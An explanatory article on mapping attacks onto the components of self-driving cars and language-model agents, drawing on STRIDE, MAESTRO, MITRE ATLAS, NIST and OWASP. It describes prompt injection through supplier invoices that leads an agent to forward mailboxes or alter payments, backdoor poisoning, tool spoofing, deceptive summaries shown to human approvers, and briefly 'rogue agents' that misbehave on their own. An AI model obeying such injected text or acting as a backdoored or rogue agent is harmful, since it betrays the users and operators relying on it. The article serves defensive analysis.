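# Mapping threat and attack models onto the components of autonomous AI systems for safety analysis

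## What is mapped onto what, and why?

Threat mapping is used to work out which parts of a computer system an attack can reach and what could follow from it. An analyst lists the threats and the parts of the system, links each threat to the parts it could affect, and records the reason for each link. The practice comes from software security, and engineers now apply it to autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Examples include self-driving cars and software agents that read a person's email, run code and book flights.

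Research on attacks tends to stop before it answers the questions that matter for a system's safety. A security researcher may show that stickers on a stop sign make an image classifier report a speed limit. The engineer responsible for a particular car still has to find out whether the car uses such a classifier, whether another component would catch the error, and whether the car would drive through a junction without stopping. The engineer can record the answers in a mapping from attacks to the car's components.

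### Safety and security

Security concerns harm that somebody intends, while safety concerns harm from any cause, such as a worn brake pad, a programming mistake or an attacker. If a thief copies the trip history from a self-driving car, security has failed because the owner's private information has been exposed, but the car brakes and steers as before.

Menon and Vidalis define safety more narrowly, as protection from accidental failures, and security as protection from malicious attack. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of both words vary considerably between fields, so they sorted risks by whether they are malicious or accidental and whether they involve the system or its environment. In Karanikas's (2018) summary of the scheme, security risks are malicious and come from the environment, while safety risks are accidental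 and arise from the system. An attack that makes a car hit a pedestrian fits neither category well. The broader sense of safety covers this case because the pedestrian's injury counts the same whether the detector failed by chance or somebody made it fail.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that use safety cases. A mapping can supply part of the evidence, because attackers are one cause of harm that the argument should cover.

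### The terms

A threat is a way in which someone or something could cause unwanted effects in a system. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) includes any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", so a disk failure counts as well as a burglary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat more narrowly, as harm that comes through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. An attack that puts stickers on a stop sign does not fit easily into that list.

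A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat become real. NIST's definition covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty implementation.

A threat model describes who might attack and what aims, knowledge and access they have. An attack model describes where one kind of attack enters the system, its steps and its immediate effect. For example, "a passer-by with a printer and no access to the car's software" belongs in a threat model, while "print a pattern, stick it on the sign, wait for the detector to misread it" is an attack model. Usage is loose here too. Shostack (2008) observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people use "threat" for both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong, and "threat model" for both a statement of requirements and the finished analysis of a design.

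A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some external conditions. For example, a car going too fast to stop within the distance its cameras can see is in a hazardous state, and harm follows if someone is standing in the road. Fog is not a hazard in this sense, because no designer controls it.

A component is a part of the system with its own function. An interface is a point where data or commands pass between components, or between the system and the outside. A trust boundary is a line that data or commands cross when they pass between parties or parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective thing on a system diagram, because trust depends on the purpose. For example, most people trust a dentist to work on their teeth but not on their spark plugs.

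### A vehicle and an agent

Two kinds of system serve as examples throughout, the first of which is an autonomous vehicle. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual modules. Perception turns sensor data into objects such as pedestrians and signs. Localisation works out the vehicle's position and orientation, planning chooses a path, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Some vehicles replace these modules with one end-to-end model that maps sensor data directly to control actions, which leaves an analyst fewer interfaces to examine.

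The second is a language-model agent, which consists of a language model that plans steps, a memory that keeps information between steps or sessions, and tools through which the model acts, such as a web browser or a payment service. Analysts differ over how finely to divide it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) adds design patterns (set ways of structuring the agent's reasoning) and guardrails to the model, memory and tools. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's goal and record of progress as a separate part, because an attacker who alters the goal can redirect every later step without changing the model.

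Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that older software mostly lacks. Conventional programs treat untrusted input as data, but a language model receives data and instructions in a single stream, as Microsoft explains in its guidance on threat modelling for AI. The trust boundary therefore runs through the model's input. In prompt injection, the model follows text placed in that input as an instruction, against its operator's or user's intent. For example, an attacker might add a line to a supplier's invoice instructing an agent to forward the whole mailbox. Baek and colleagues describe a longer attack, in which a malicious document corrupts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory, and later triggers an unauthorised action.

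### Describing the attacker

An attacker's aim, knowledge and access determine which links in a mapping deserve attention. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists three aims for attacks on predictive models, such as image classifiers: to stop the system from responding in time, to make it give wrong outputs, or to extract private information about the model or its training data.

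Threat models sort attackers into three classes by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers set by training). NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Researchers use the much stronger white-box assumption to test a system against the worst case.

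NIST classifies attackers' access by whether they can change the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at run time, and by whether they can send queries. Two common families of attack follow from these distinctions.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input at run time. In one early formulation that NIST describes, the attacker has an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label t, and looks for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label:

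minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖₂ measures the overall size of the change. A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image accordingly. A black-box attacker can use a different model to build the altered image and then try it on the target, which often works because the same change can fool both models. On a real road, the change also has to work at varying distances, at varying angles and in varying light. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on road signs.

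In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, usually by inserting or modifying training data. In one version, the backdoor, the attacker trains the model to respond wrongly to a chosen pattern and otherwise behave normally. The attacker then shows the pattern at run time, and so needs access at both stages. The distinction between poisoning and evasion matters for mapping because the two can enter a system at different points. Evasion of a sign detector enters at the camera, while poisoning of the same detector may enter years earlier at a data supplier, through someone with no access to the car.

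Either attack first produces a component-level error, which is a wrong output from one part. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use "system-level failure" only for behaviour of the whole vehicle that violates its functional or safety requirements, such as a collision.

### Attack trees and STRIDE

Two methods from 1999 still shape how analysts find threats. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised one of them, a diagram that begins with the attacker's goal. (Edward Amoroso had described a similar "threat tree" in a 1994 textbook.) In Schneier's example, the goal at the root is to open a safe, and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in advance. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get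 the owner to say the numbers.

The analyst estimates a cost for each entry at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then be hiring thugs to threaten the owner, at $60,000. Schneier also insisted that the tree is of little use without an idea of who the attacker is, since organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery.

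STRIDE starts from the design of the product. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out at Microsoft in the paper from which the definition of a threat above comes. It appeared in an internal journal, and according to Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for more than a decade. The name is made from the initials of six categories of threat. A chart that Shostack drew up for Microsoft's development teams pairs each with the security property it violates:

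| Category | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (users and systems are who they claim to be) | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity (only the right people change data or code) | Altering a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can plausibly deny what they did) | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality (only the right people see data) | Publishing a customer list |
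| Denial of service | Availability (the system works when people need it) | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation (people do only what they have permission to do) | A limited user becomes an administrator |

All the examples come from ordinary software, and analysts have had to adapt the categories for AI.

### The mapping as a table

The usual form of a mapping is a table with threats in rows and parts of the system in columns. A filled cell needs a reason for the link, an assumed attacker, a consequence and a response. Here is a small invented one for a self-driving car:

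| Threat | Perception | Localisation | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign (evasion) | Reason: the camera takes in whatever stands by the road. Attacker: a passer-by who has studied a similar detector. Consequence: the detector reports a speed limit. Response: compare detections with the stop signs on the stored map. | | | |
| Doctored training images (poisoning) | Reason: the detector's maker buys images from outside. Attacker: an employee of the image supplier. Consequence: the detector misses pedestrians who carry a certain pattern. Response: trace the origin of every batch. | | | |
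| False satellite-positioning signals | | Reason: the receiver does not check who sent a signal. Attacker: someone near the road with a transmitter. Consequence: the car computes a wrong position. Response: compare with the distance the wheels have turned. | | |

Nine of the twelve cells are empty, and a reader cannot tell why. For example, the cell for doctored images and planning may be empty because the planner is hand-written code with no training data to poison. If the planner learned from recorded drives, the team may not have considered the threat, or may have accepted the risk. The cell for stickers and planning is ambiguous because the stickers never touch the planner, but perception passes it the wrong sign. An analyst has to decide whether a cell records only where a threat enters or also where its effects arrive, and apply that choice consistently.

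An early Microsoft table shows how easily blank cells can mislead. In it, Hernan and colleagues matched four kinds of system element with the six STRIDE categories. They assigned tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows and data stores, all six categories to running programs, and spoofing and repudiation to people and outside systems. The other ten of the 24 cells are blank. Shostack later wrote that the table reflected the problems for which Microsoft issued updates, and did not claim that it applied everywhere. He thought one of the blanks, information disclosure by an outside party, described some privacy problems well.

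In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) found something similar in research on agents. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven agent layers by four time spans over which an attack can unfold. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone and allows for an error of one paper in any cell, so the counts could change. The grid also leaves out most of what companies deploy without publishing.

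Analysts can easily remedy this by writing "impossible", "not considered" or "accepted" in the cell, and giving a reason when they write "impossible" or "accepted". Kohnfelder and Garg already wanted product teams to name the threats they would leave unaddressed and explain why. Shostack puts accepting a risk last among four responses, after redesign, standard protections and custom-built ones. Low probability alone is a poor reason to leave a threat unaddressed in a system with many users. Microsoft points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide deployment.

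Even a table with no blanks would not prove the system secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined. They add that threats often appear only then, because the larger system breaks an assumption that one of its parts relied on. For example, connecting a program written for an office network to the internet can expose it to attacks it was not designed to resist.

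## How is the system divided into parts?

An analyst can attach a threat only to a part that the system description includes. The invented table for a self-driving car has columns for perception, localisation, planning and control, but none for the radio link that carries the carmaker's software updates. A team could fill in all twelve cells, with reasons, and never consider an attack on that link.

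Engineers usually divide the system into parts using one of four kinds of description: a data-flow diagram, a chain of functions, a set of layers, or a list of an agent's components.

### Data-flow diagrams

Software security analysts traditionally describe a system with a data-flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of elements, which Microsoft's early table matched with the STRIDE categories: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and outside entities (people and systems beyond the designers' control). Analysts also mark trust boundaries across the flows. They often start by drawing the whole system as one process, then add detail where data cross a boundary.

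In a data flow diagram of an agent that pays invoices, for example, the suppliers are outside entities, and the mailbox that receives their invoices is a data store. The agent's program is a process. It reads the mailbox, sends the text to a language model run by another company, and uses the model's answer to send a payment order to a bank. Trust boundaries cross the flows from the suppliers, to and from the model's host, and to the bank. An analyst can follow the arrows to see that a supplier's words pass through the mailbox, the agent and the model, and can affect a payment.

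The arrows in a data-flow diagram do not show how text can affect the component that receives it. For example, an arrow labelled "invoice text" does not show that the invoice could contain a prompt injection. Agents also fit poorly into the diagram's four kinds of element. In *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, the security firm Bishop Fox points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One process may trust the agent as an insider while another has to treat it as a possible attacker.

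The choice of element affects the analysis because Microsoft's table assigned all six STRIDE categories to a process but only spoofing and repudiation to an outside entity. An analyst who follows the table and draws a partner company's agent as an outside entity will ask whether somebody could impersonate the agent, but might not think to ask whether somebody had tampered with it.

Data-flow diagrams also leave out which part has authority over which. Safety engineers use control-structure diagrams, which show commands and feedback, for that purpose.

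### Functional chains in vehicles

Vehicle engineers usually describe a car as a chain of functions. Sensors feed perception and localisation, which feed planning, which feeds control. An error would travel along the chain in this order, so an analyst who finds that stickers make the car misread a sign knows to look at the planner next.

Engineers sometimes divide the chain in different places. To study attacks, *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) expands perception, planning and control into seven layers. It separates the merging of data from several sensors from perception and makes it its own layer. It also adds layers for the driver's controls and displays, for communication with other vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, and for a coordinator that monitors the other layers. The added layers give an analyst a place to record attacks such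 as a forged message from another car or a false warning on the dashboard.

This scheme has no localisation layer. False satellite-positioning signals, which the table above lists under localisation, would enter at the perception layer and corrupt the car's estimated position in the data-merging layer. Two teams using different schemes could therefore record the same attack under different headings, and each might think the other had missed it. Tsai and colleagues say they tailored their layers to one kind of analysis and do not offer them as a universal scheme.

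Describing a system as a chain of functions can also leave out the files that perform them. Tsai and colleagues tested two attacks on a small research car: blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software. One of their defences compares the car's behaviour with a model of normal driving. Another computes a hash of the software files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and rechecks it while the car is running. An analyst who considered only sensor input would miss the tampering, so the perception column needs a separate entry for the stored model and its settings.

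In a modular car, an engineer can read the list of objects that perception sends to the planner and notice that a pedestrian is missing. A single end-to-end network does not have to produce such a list. If stickers on a stop sign make the car drive through a junction, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the network missed the sign or detected it and did not brake. Some designers also train the network to report the objects it detects, but the steering may not depend on that report. Training data also deserve closer attention in an end-to-end car, because there may be no hand-written planner to limit what the network has learned to do.

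### Layers and elements

Security frameworks for AI often sort a system's technology into broad groups without tracing data through it. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, use four groups, which they call system elements. SAFE-AI is a framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, for choosing security controls against threats to AI. Its elements are:

- the environment, which includes the network, computing hardware and storage
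- the AI platform, which includes the operating system and application software
- the AI model, which turns inputs into outputs
- the AI data, which means data for training and tuning models

Kressel and colleagues treat the four elements as comprehensive, so that every risk belongs to at least one of them. The narrow definition of AI data makes some risks harder to assign. In the invoice agent, a new invoice is not AI data, because nobody trains the model on it. An analyst can still record a malicious invoice under the model, which receives it as input, but the four elements do not show the route from the supplier to the bank.

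Training data have the opposite problem. Suppose the company tuned the model on its past invoices, and a dishonest clerk added examples in which one supplier changes its bank details and the agent pays without checking. The data-flow diagram of the running agent contains neither the old invoices nor the tuning program, so the analyst cannot assign the clerk's attack to any part of it. In SAFE-AI, the attack falls under AI data. The analyst could also fix the omission by drawing a second data-flow diagram for the tuning process.

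MAESTRO, a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance published for agents, divides the technology more finely. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, sets out seven layers. The right-hand column shows where the parts of the invoice agent might go:

| Layer | Contents | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and business applications | Staff, the bank's service, suppliers' own agents |
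| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across every other layer, including AI agents that do security work | Access rules, a fraud-detection agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Test invoices, activity logs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or local machines on which agents run | Rented servers |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | The code library that connects the model to the bank |
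| 2. Data operations | Databases, retrieval systems and data preparation | Past invoices, supplier records |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI models | The language model |

The layers include parts that a data-flow diagram of a running agent often omits. For example, Huang warns that attackers could feed false data to the monitoring system to hide an incident, or rig a benchmark so that their own agent scores well. Huang pays less attention to the agent's internal workings. Manipulation of an agent's goal is in the ecosystem layer, alongside fake reviews in an agent marketplace, although the two need very different defences. The security layer also overlaps with all the others, so an attack on the access rules for supplier records belongs in both layer 2 and layer 6.

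*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies the seven layers to an agent that watches a computer network for faults and intrusions. The paper also divides the agent into seven modules: packet capture, performance analysis, security detection, reporting and logging, a language model, a control channel and a dashboard. The agent runs in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Malicious code in a container clearly belongs in layer 4, but the list of modules does not include containers.

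The layers were less helpful for one of the two attacks that Zambare and colleagues tried, which altered the agent's stored log of past events. In the list of modules, the log clearly belongs to reporting and logging. Among the layers, it could belong to data operations, because the agent stores it, or to observability, where Zambare and colleagues place performance logs. Their threat summary gives the MAESTRO layers for altered alert history as "Memory + Reasoning", but neither is one of the seven, so a reader could not tell which layer's controls should protect the log.

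The layers have since changed. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review, with ten layers in three domains and cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The new version follows a reference architecture from the same month, the alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), in which layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, whereas layer 5 in Huang's original is evaluation and observability. An old mapping that records a threat only as "layer 5" could therefore mislead a reader who knows the new version, so a mapping should give the layer's name and the version.

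### Agent architectures

Descriptions written for agents stay closer to the software that developers build. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, sets out a reference architecture in *Agentic AI* (2025). It begins with an application that takes a user's request in ordinary language, sometimes with files or images. The application uses one or more language models, which may run locally or elsewhere. It also uses tools, other services, and storage for long-term memory and reference documents.

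The architecture distinguishes two ways of calling a tool. The application's own framework can handle the call, or the model can return the text of a call for the agent to run. A diagram of the invoice agent with a single arrow from "agent" to "bank" would not show which one is used. The second would let the model write the payment order itself, so a malicious invoice that changed the model's output could change the amount or the account number.

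Planning and short-term memory are harder to find in the architecture. OWASP lists planning, memory and tool use as capabilities of an agent, but warns that developers usually build them into the software rather than run them as separate components. An analyst can still draw a box labelled "planner", as long as readers do not assume that it has an interface where developers could add a security control.

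OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), written for people who build and defend agents, divides an agent into six key components. According to Security Careers Help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier*, they include the language model, which does the reasoning, and orchestration, which controls the order of the agent's work. Separating the two helps an analyst distinguish a bad decision by the model from a fault in the code that acts on it. If the invoice agent pays twice, the model may have issued two payment requests, or the orchestration code may have repeated a single request. In November 2026 OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which covers single agents, groups of agents, the supply chain, and identity and access controls.

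*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's general guidelines on AI, recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. One of its examples is a system that takes on new clients automatically. Such a system might receive documents, check identity and then open an account, and an analyst can ask at each step who supplied the information and what the next step will do with it.

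A workflow is easiest to draw when the developers have fixed the steps in advance. OWASP describes a range of designs, from fixed code to agents whose next step depends entirely on the model's reasoning and the conversation so far. A workflow diagram of such an agent shows only some of the possible paths and could omit the one an attacker would use. For example, an onboarding agent might send a client's documents to an outside address because one of the documents it read contained instructions to do so. It is useful to add a list of every tool the agent can call, since this shows what the agent could do in any order.

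### How finely to divide

Dividing a system into more parts gives an analyst more places to look, but also more work. A system with n parts has up to n(n − 1) one-way connections to examine, which is 12 for four parts and 380 for twenty. Most systems have far fewer, but the analyst still has to find out which ones exist.

Splitting a part is most useful when different people control the halves, when an attack would affect them differently, or when a check could sit between them. OWASP, for example, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists. A false bank account number in short-term memory might misdirect one payment, while the same number in long-term memory could misdirect payments for months. The two also need different responses, because ending the session clears only short-term memory.

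Drawing a main component and its backup as a single box can also hide a shared weakness. Tsai and colleagues propose that a car should switch to a trusted fallback module when a detector signals that the main one has failed. If the analyst draws both modules as one "perception" box, the diagram doesn't show whether they use the same camera. If they do, blinding that camera would disable both.

Two careful analysts may divide the same agent differently. For example, OWASP lists the document stores from which an agent retrieves information as supporting services, but acknowledges that they could count as tools. Either choice works if everyone on the team makes the same one.

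### Development and suppliers

Some parts of an AI system, such as training data, labelling instructions, tuning programs and test sets, are used before the system is released and may be absent from the finished product. An attacker who changes them can still change how the system behaves or whether it passes its tests. Trend Micro's *The Road to Agentic AI* includes some of these parts in its data layer, which covers storage throughout an agent's life, from training data to memory at run time.

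A tuned model may also carry development data into the running system. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, engineers must assume that the information is now part of the model, because someone may be able to extract it by asking the right questions. Copying a model tuned on customer records to a poorly protected test machine could expose the records. A data-flow diagram that shows such a model only as a process leaves out this risk, so the analyst should mark the model as a data store too.

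When a part comes from an outside supplier, the analyst may know little more than that it exists. Kressel and colleagues expect most organisations to acquire large language models, because training one is so expensive, and to have little or no way of determining the risks. Carmakers face a similar problem when they buy a camera that already contains a pedestrian detector. The analyst can still record the supplier and version in the mapping, along with what the buyer has tested and what it has accepted without testing. The team can also use that record to see which cells to revisit when the supplier changes the model.

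Some threat frameworks leave supply chains to other documents. OWASP's agent guidance notes that agent frameworks worsen supply-chain risks, but refers readers to a separate OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. A team that took its columns from the agent guidance alone could overlook an attack on the code library it used to build the agent.

### People who approve actions

Many agents ask a person to approve important actions. OWASP lists this as a design pattern, "human-in-the-loop collaboration", and gives the example of a diagnostic tool that makes recommendations while doctors make the final decisions, but it does not list the doctor as a component. Zambare and colleagues let administrators accept or override their network agent's decisions through the dashboard, but put human operators in the ecosystem layer with outside agents.

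There is a good case for giving the approver a column, because an approver receives information, makes a decision and passes it on, and can make mistakes at any of these points. Microsoft's early table would prompt an analyst to ask whether somebody could impersonate the approver, but not whether somebody could deceive them. Tsai and colleagues come closer to covering deception for vehicles, since their driver-interface layer includes attacks on the dashboard that confuse the driver into unsafe manoeuvres.

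The column should record what the approver sees and where it comes from. Suppose a clerk approves each of the invoice agent's payments after reading a summary that the language model wrote. A malicious invoice could then change both the payment and the summary. A diagram with a box marked "human approval" between the agent and the bank would make the payment and the summary look independent. Showing the clerk the bank details from the company's own supplier records would provide a check that does not pass through the model.

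## Where do the threats come from?

An analyst can find threats for a mapping by looking up recorded attacks or by studying the system's design for ways to attack it. The main catalogues of attacks on AI come from MITRE, NIST, OWASP and Cisco.

Teams that use a catalogue of attacks don't have to think up every attack themselves, and they can all use the same names. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

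### What an entry contains

MITRE modelled its catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. MITRE also lists mitigations for the techniques, and case studies that break an attack down into the techniques it used. In one case study, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one.

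The stickers on the stop sign fall under ATLAS sub-technique AML.T0008.003, which covers acquiring or making physical objects for an attack. These include patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, and laser pointers that disrupt sensors. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces the entry in its own database. Putting the sticker on the sign and fooling the detector are separate steps, and an analyst needs other ATLAS entries for them.

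The attackers' aims, knowledge and access described earlier come from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classes each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For example, an energy-latency attack aims to disrupt availability by sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process, and it requires only the ability to send queries. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds the goal of misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the model.

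The capabilities are especially useful for mapping because they suggest where an attack enters. An attacker with "resource control" can change documents or web pages that the model reads at run time. In the invoice agent, a supplier has this capability, and the attack enters through the mailbox. An attacker with "training data control" could be the clerk who prepares past invoices for tuning.

OWASP's entries are much broader. Its 2025 list for language-model applications and its December 2025 list for agents each contain ten risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the agent list. One entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers cases where a polished explanation misleads a person into approving a harmful action, which would prompt an analyst to ask about the clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments. Another, "Rogue Agents",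 covers agents that misbehave of their own accord, so it may not involve an attacker.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, try to combine all of this in one scheme of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The report illustrates the format with "Trusted Agent Spoofing", which has a definition, a list of methods and a scenario. In the scenario, an attacker registers a malicious tool with the same name as a genuine database tool but a higher priority, so agents call the attacker's tool instead.

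The framework also covers harmful output, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice, whether or not an attacker caused it. Of its 112 sub-techniques, 25 are types of harmful content and only one concerns sensor spoofing, so the framework is likely to be more useful to chatbot developers than to vehicle engineers.

### The evidence behind an entry

A catalogue can list an attack that criminals use every week beside one that has only ever worked in a laboratory. MITRE addressed this in September 2025 by giving each ATLAS technique a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

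- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers.
- **Realised:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The maturity levels matter for likelihood because a realised technique has already worked despite obstacles that a laboratory can remove. An attacker thought it worth the effort and succeeded without the owner's help. A feasible technique may have worked only because the researchers had full knowledge of the model. The attack on Proofpoint's filter would count as demonstrated, since Vassilev and colleagues report that it did not lead to attacks by anyone else. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users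 sort techniques by maturity, so a team with little time could start with the realised ones.

However, a maturity level is assigned to a technique, not to a particular target. If fraudsters have fooled a face-recognition service, evasion counts as realised, even for a carmaker whose detectors nobody has attacked. A new kind of system may also have few realised attacks because few people use it yet.

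The OWASP lists rest on expert judgement. Hundreds of people contributed to the agent list, and its review board included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The ranking does not measure how often attacks happen, so "Agent Goal Hijack", ranked first, is not necessarily more common than "Memory and Context Poisoning", ranked sixth. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example incident for six of the ten risks, which shows that these six can occur but not how often they do.

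The threat catalogues are not fully independent, so finding the same threat in several of them is less reassuring than it might seem. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson both worked on NIST's 2025 taxonomy and sat on OWASP's review board, and Anderson works at Cisco. Some of the agreement may come from the same people expressing the same view twice.

When a publisher compares its own catalogue with others, the results also need to be read with care. Chang and colleagues rate five sets of guidance on seven aspects of coverage and give Cisco's framework a "Yes" on all seven. They give ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added entries on agents' memory, settings and tools three months earlier.

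### Changing editions

ATLAS has grown quickly. In October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), 14 of its 16 tactics came straight from ATT&CK. Since then MITRE has added many techniques specific to AI:

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.0 (October 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
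| 5.4.0 (early 2026) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from a third-party reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives almost all the same figures for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, so they may already have been out of date by version 5.4.0. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter reported that a project with industry partners had helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They give no starting date for that count, so it can't simply be added to the table. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and the current totals are probably higher than the last row's.

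These figures measure how much MITRE has documented, not how many attacks take place. Many of the new entries concern agents, which were rare in 2021.

ATLAS entries, like MAESTRO's layers, can change after a team has mapped them. For example, version 5.0.0 renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search for the old name could miss it. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) provides the whole catalogue as a single versioned file, which a team could use to check its mapping after each release.

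Vassilev explains that NIST gave attacks identifiers in 2025 partly so that people could refer to them precisely and companies could build tools to check compliance. Cisco's identifiers are less reliable, because AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the body of its report but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix.

NIST (2026) published a draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft has a new index of attacks on agents and uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI".

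ATLAS also now overlaps with ATT&CK, the catalogue MITRE based it on. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An analyst may need both catalogues anyway, because an attacker who wants to alter a model may begin by stealing an ordinary password.

### One threat in five catalogues

Take the doctored training images from the earlier table, which an image supplier's employee uses to make a car's detector miss pedestrians who carry a certain pattern. The nearest entries in the five catalogues are quite different:

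| Catalogue | Nearest entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Planting a pattern during training and showing it to the model later |
| ATLAS | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Changing training data or labels, with or without a hidden pattern |
| OWASP list for language-model applications (2025) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Tampering with data for training, tuning or retrieval, or with the model itself |
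| OWASP list for agents (2025) | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Corrupting what an agent remembers or reads, or the outside parts it depends on |
| Cisco framework (2025) | Training Data Poisoning (AITech-6.1), Corrupted Third-Party Data (AISubtech-7.3.1), Backdoors and Trojans (AISubtech-9.2.2) | Parts of the attack, under three different objectives |

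NIST's entry is the most exact. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish a backdoor from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, and from availability poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything. They also separate "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker can't choose the labels. If the carmaker labels its own pictures, the supplier's employee would have the harder task of producing images that mislead the detector even when every label is correct.

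These distinctions affect which security controls work. Routine accuracy tests usually catch availability poisoning because it makes the model much less accurate, but a backdoored detector can pass the same tests unless they include the pattern that triggers the backdoor. A mapping that records only "poisoning" might therefore list accuracy testing as a control against backdoor attacks that the tests would miss.

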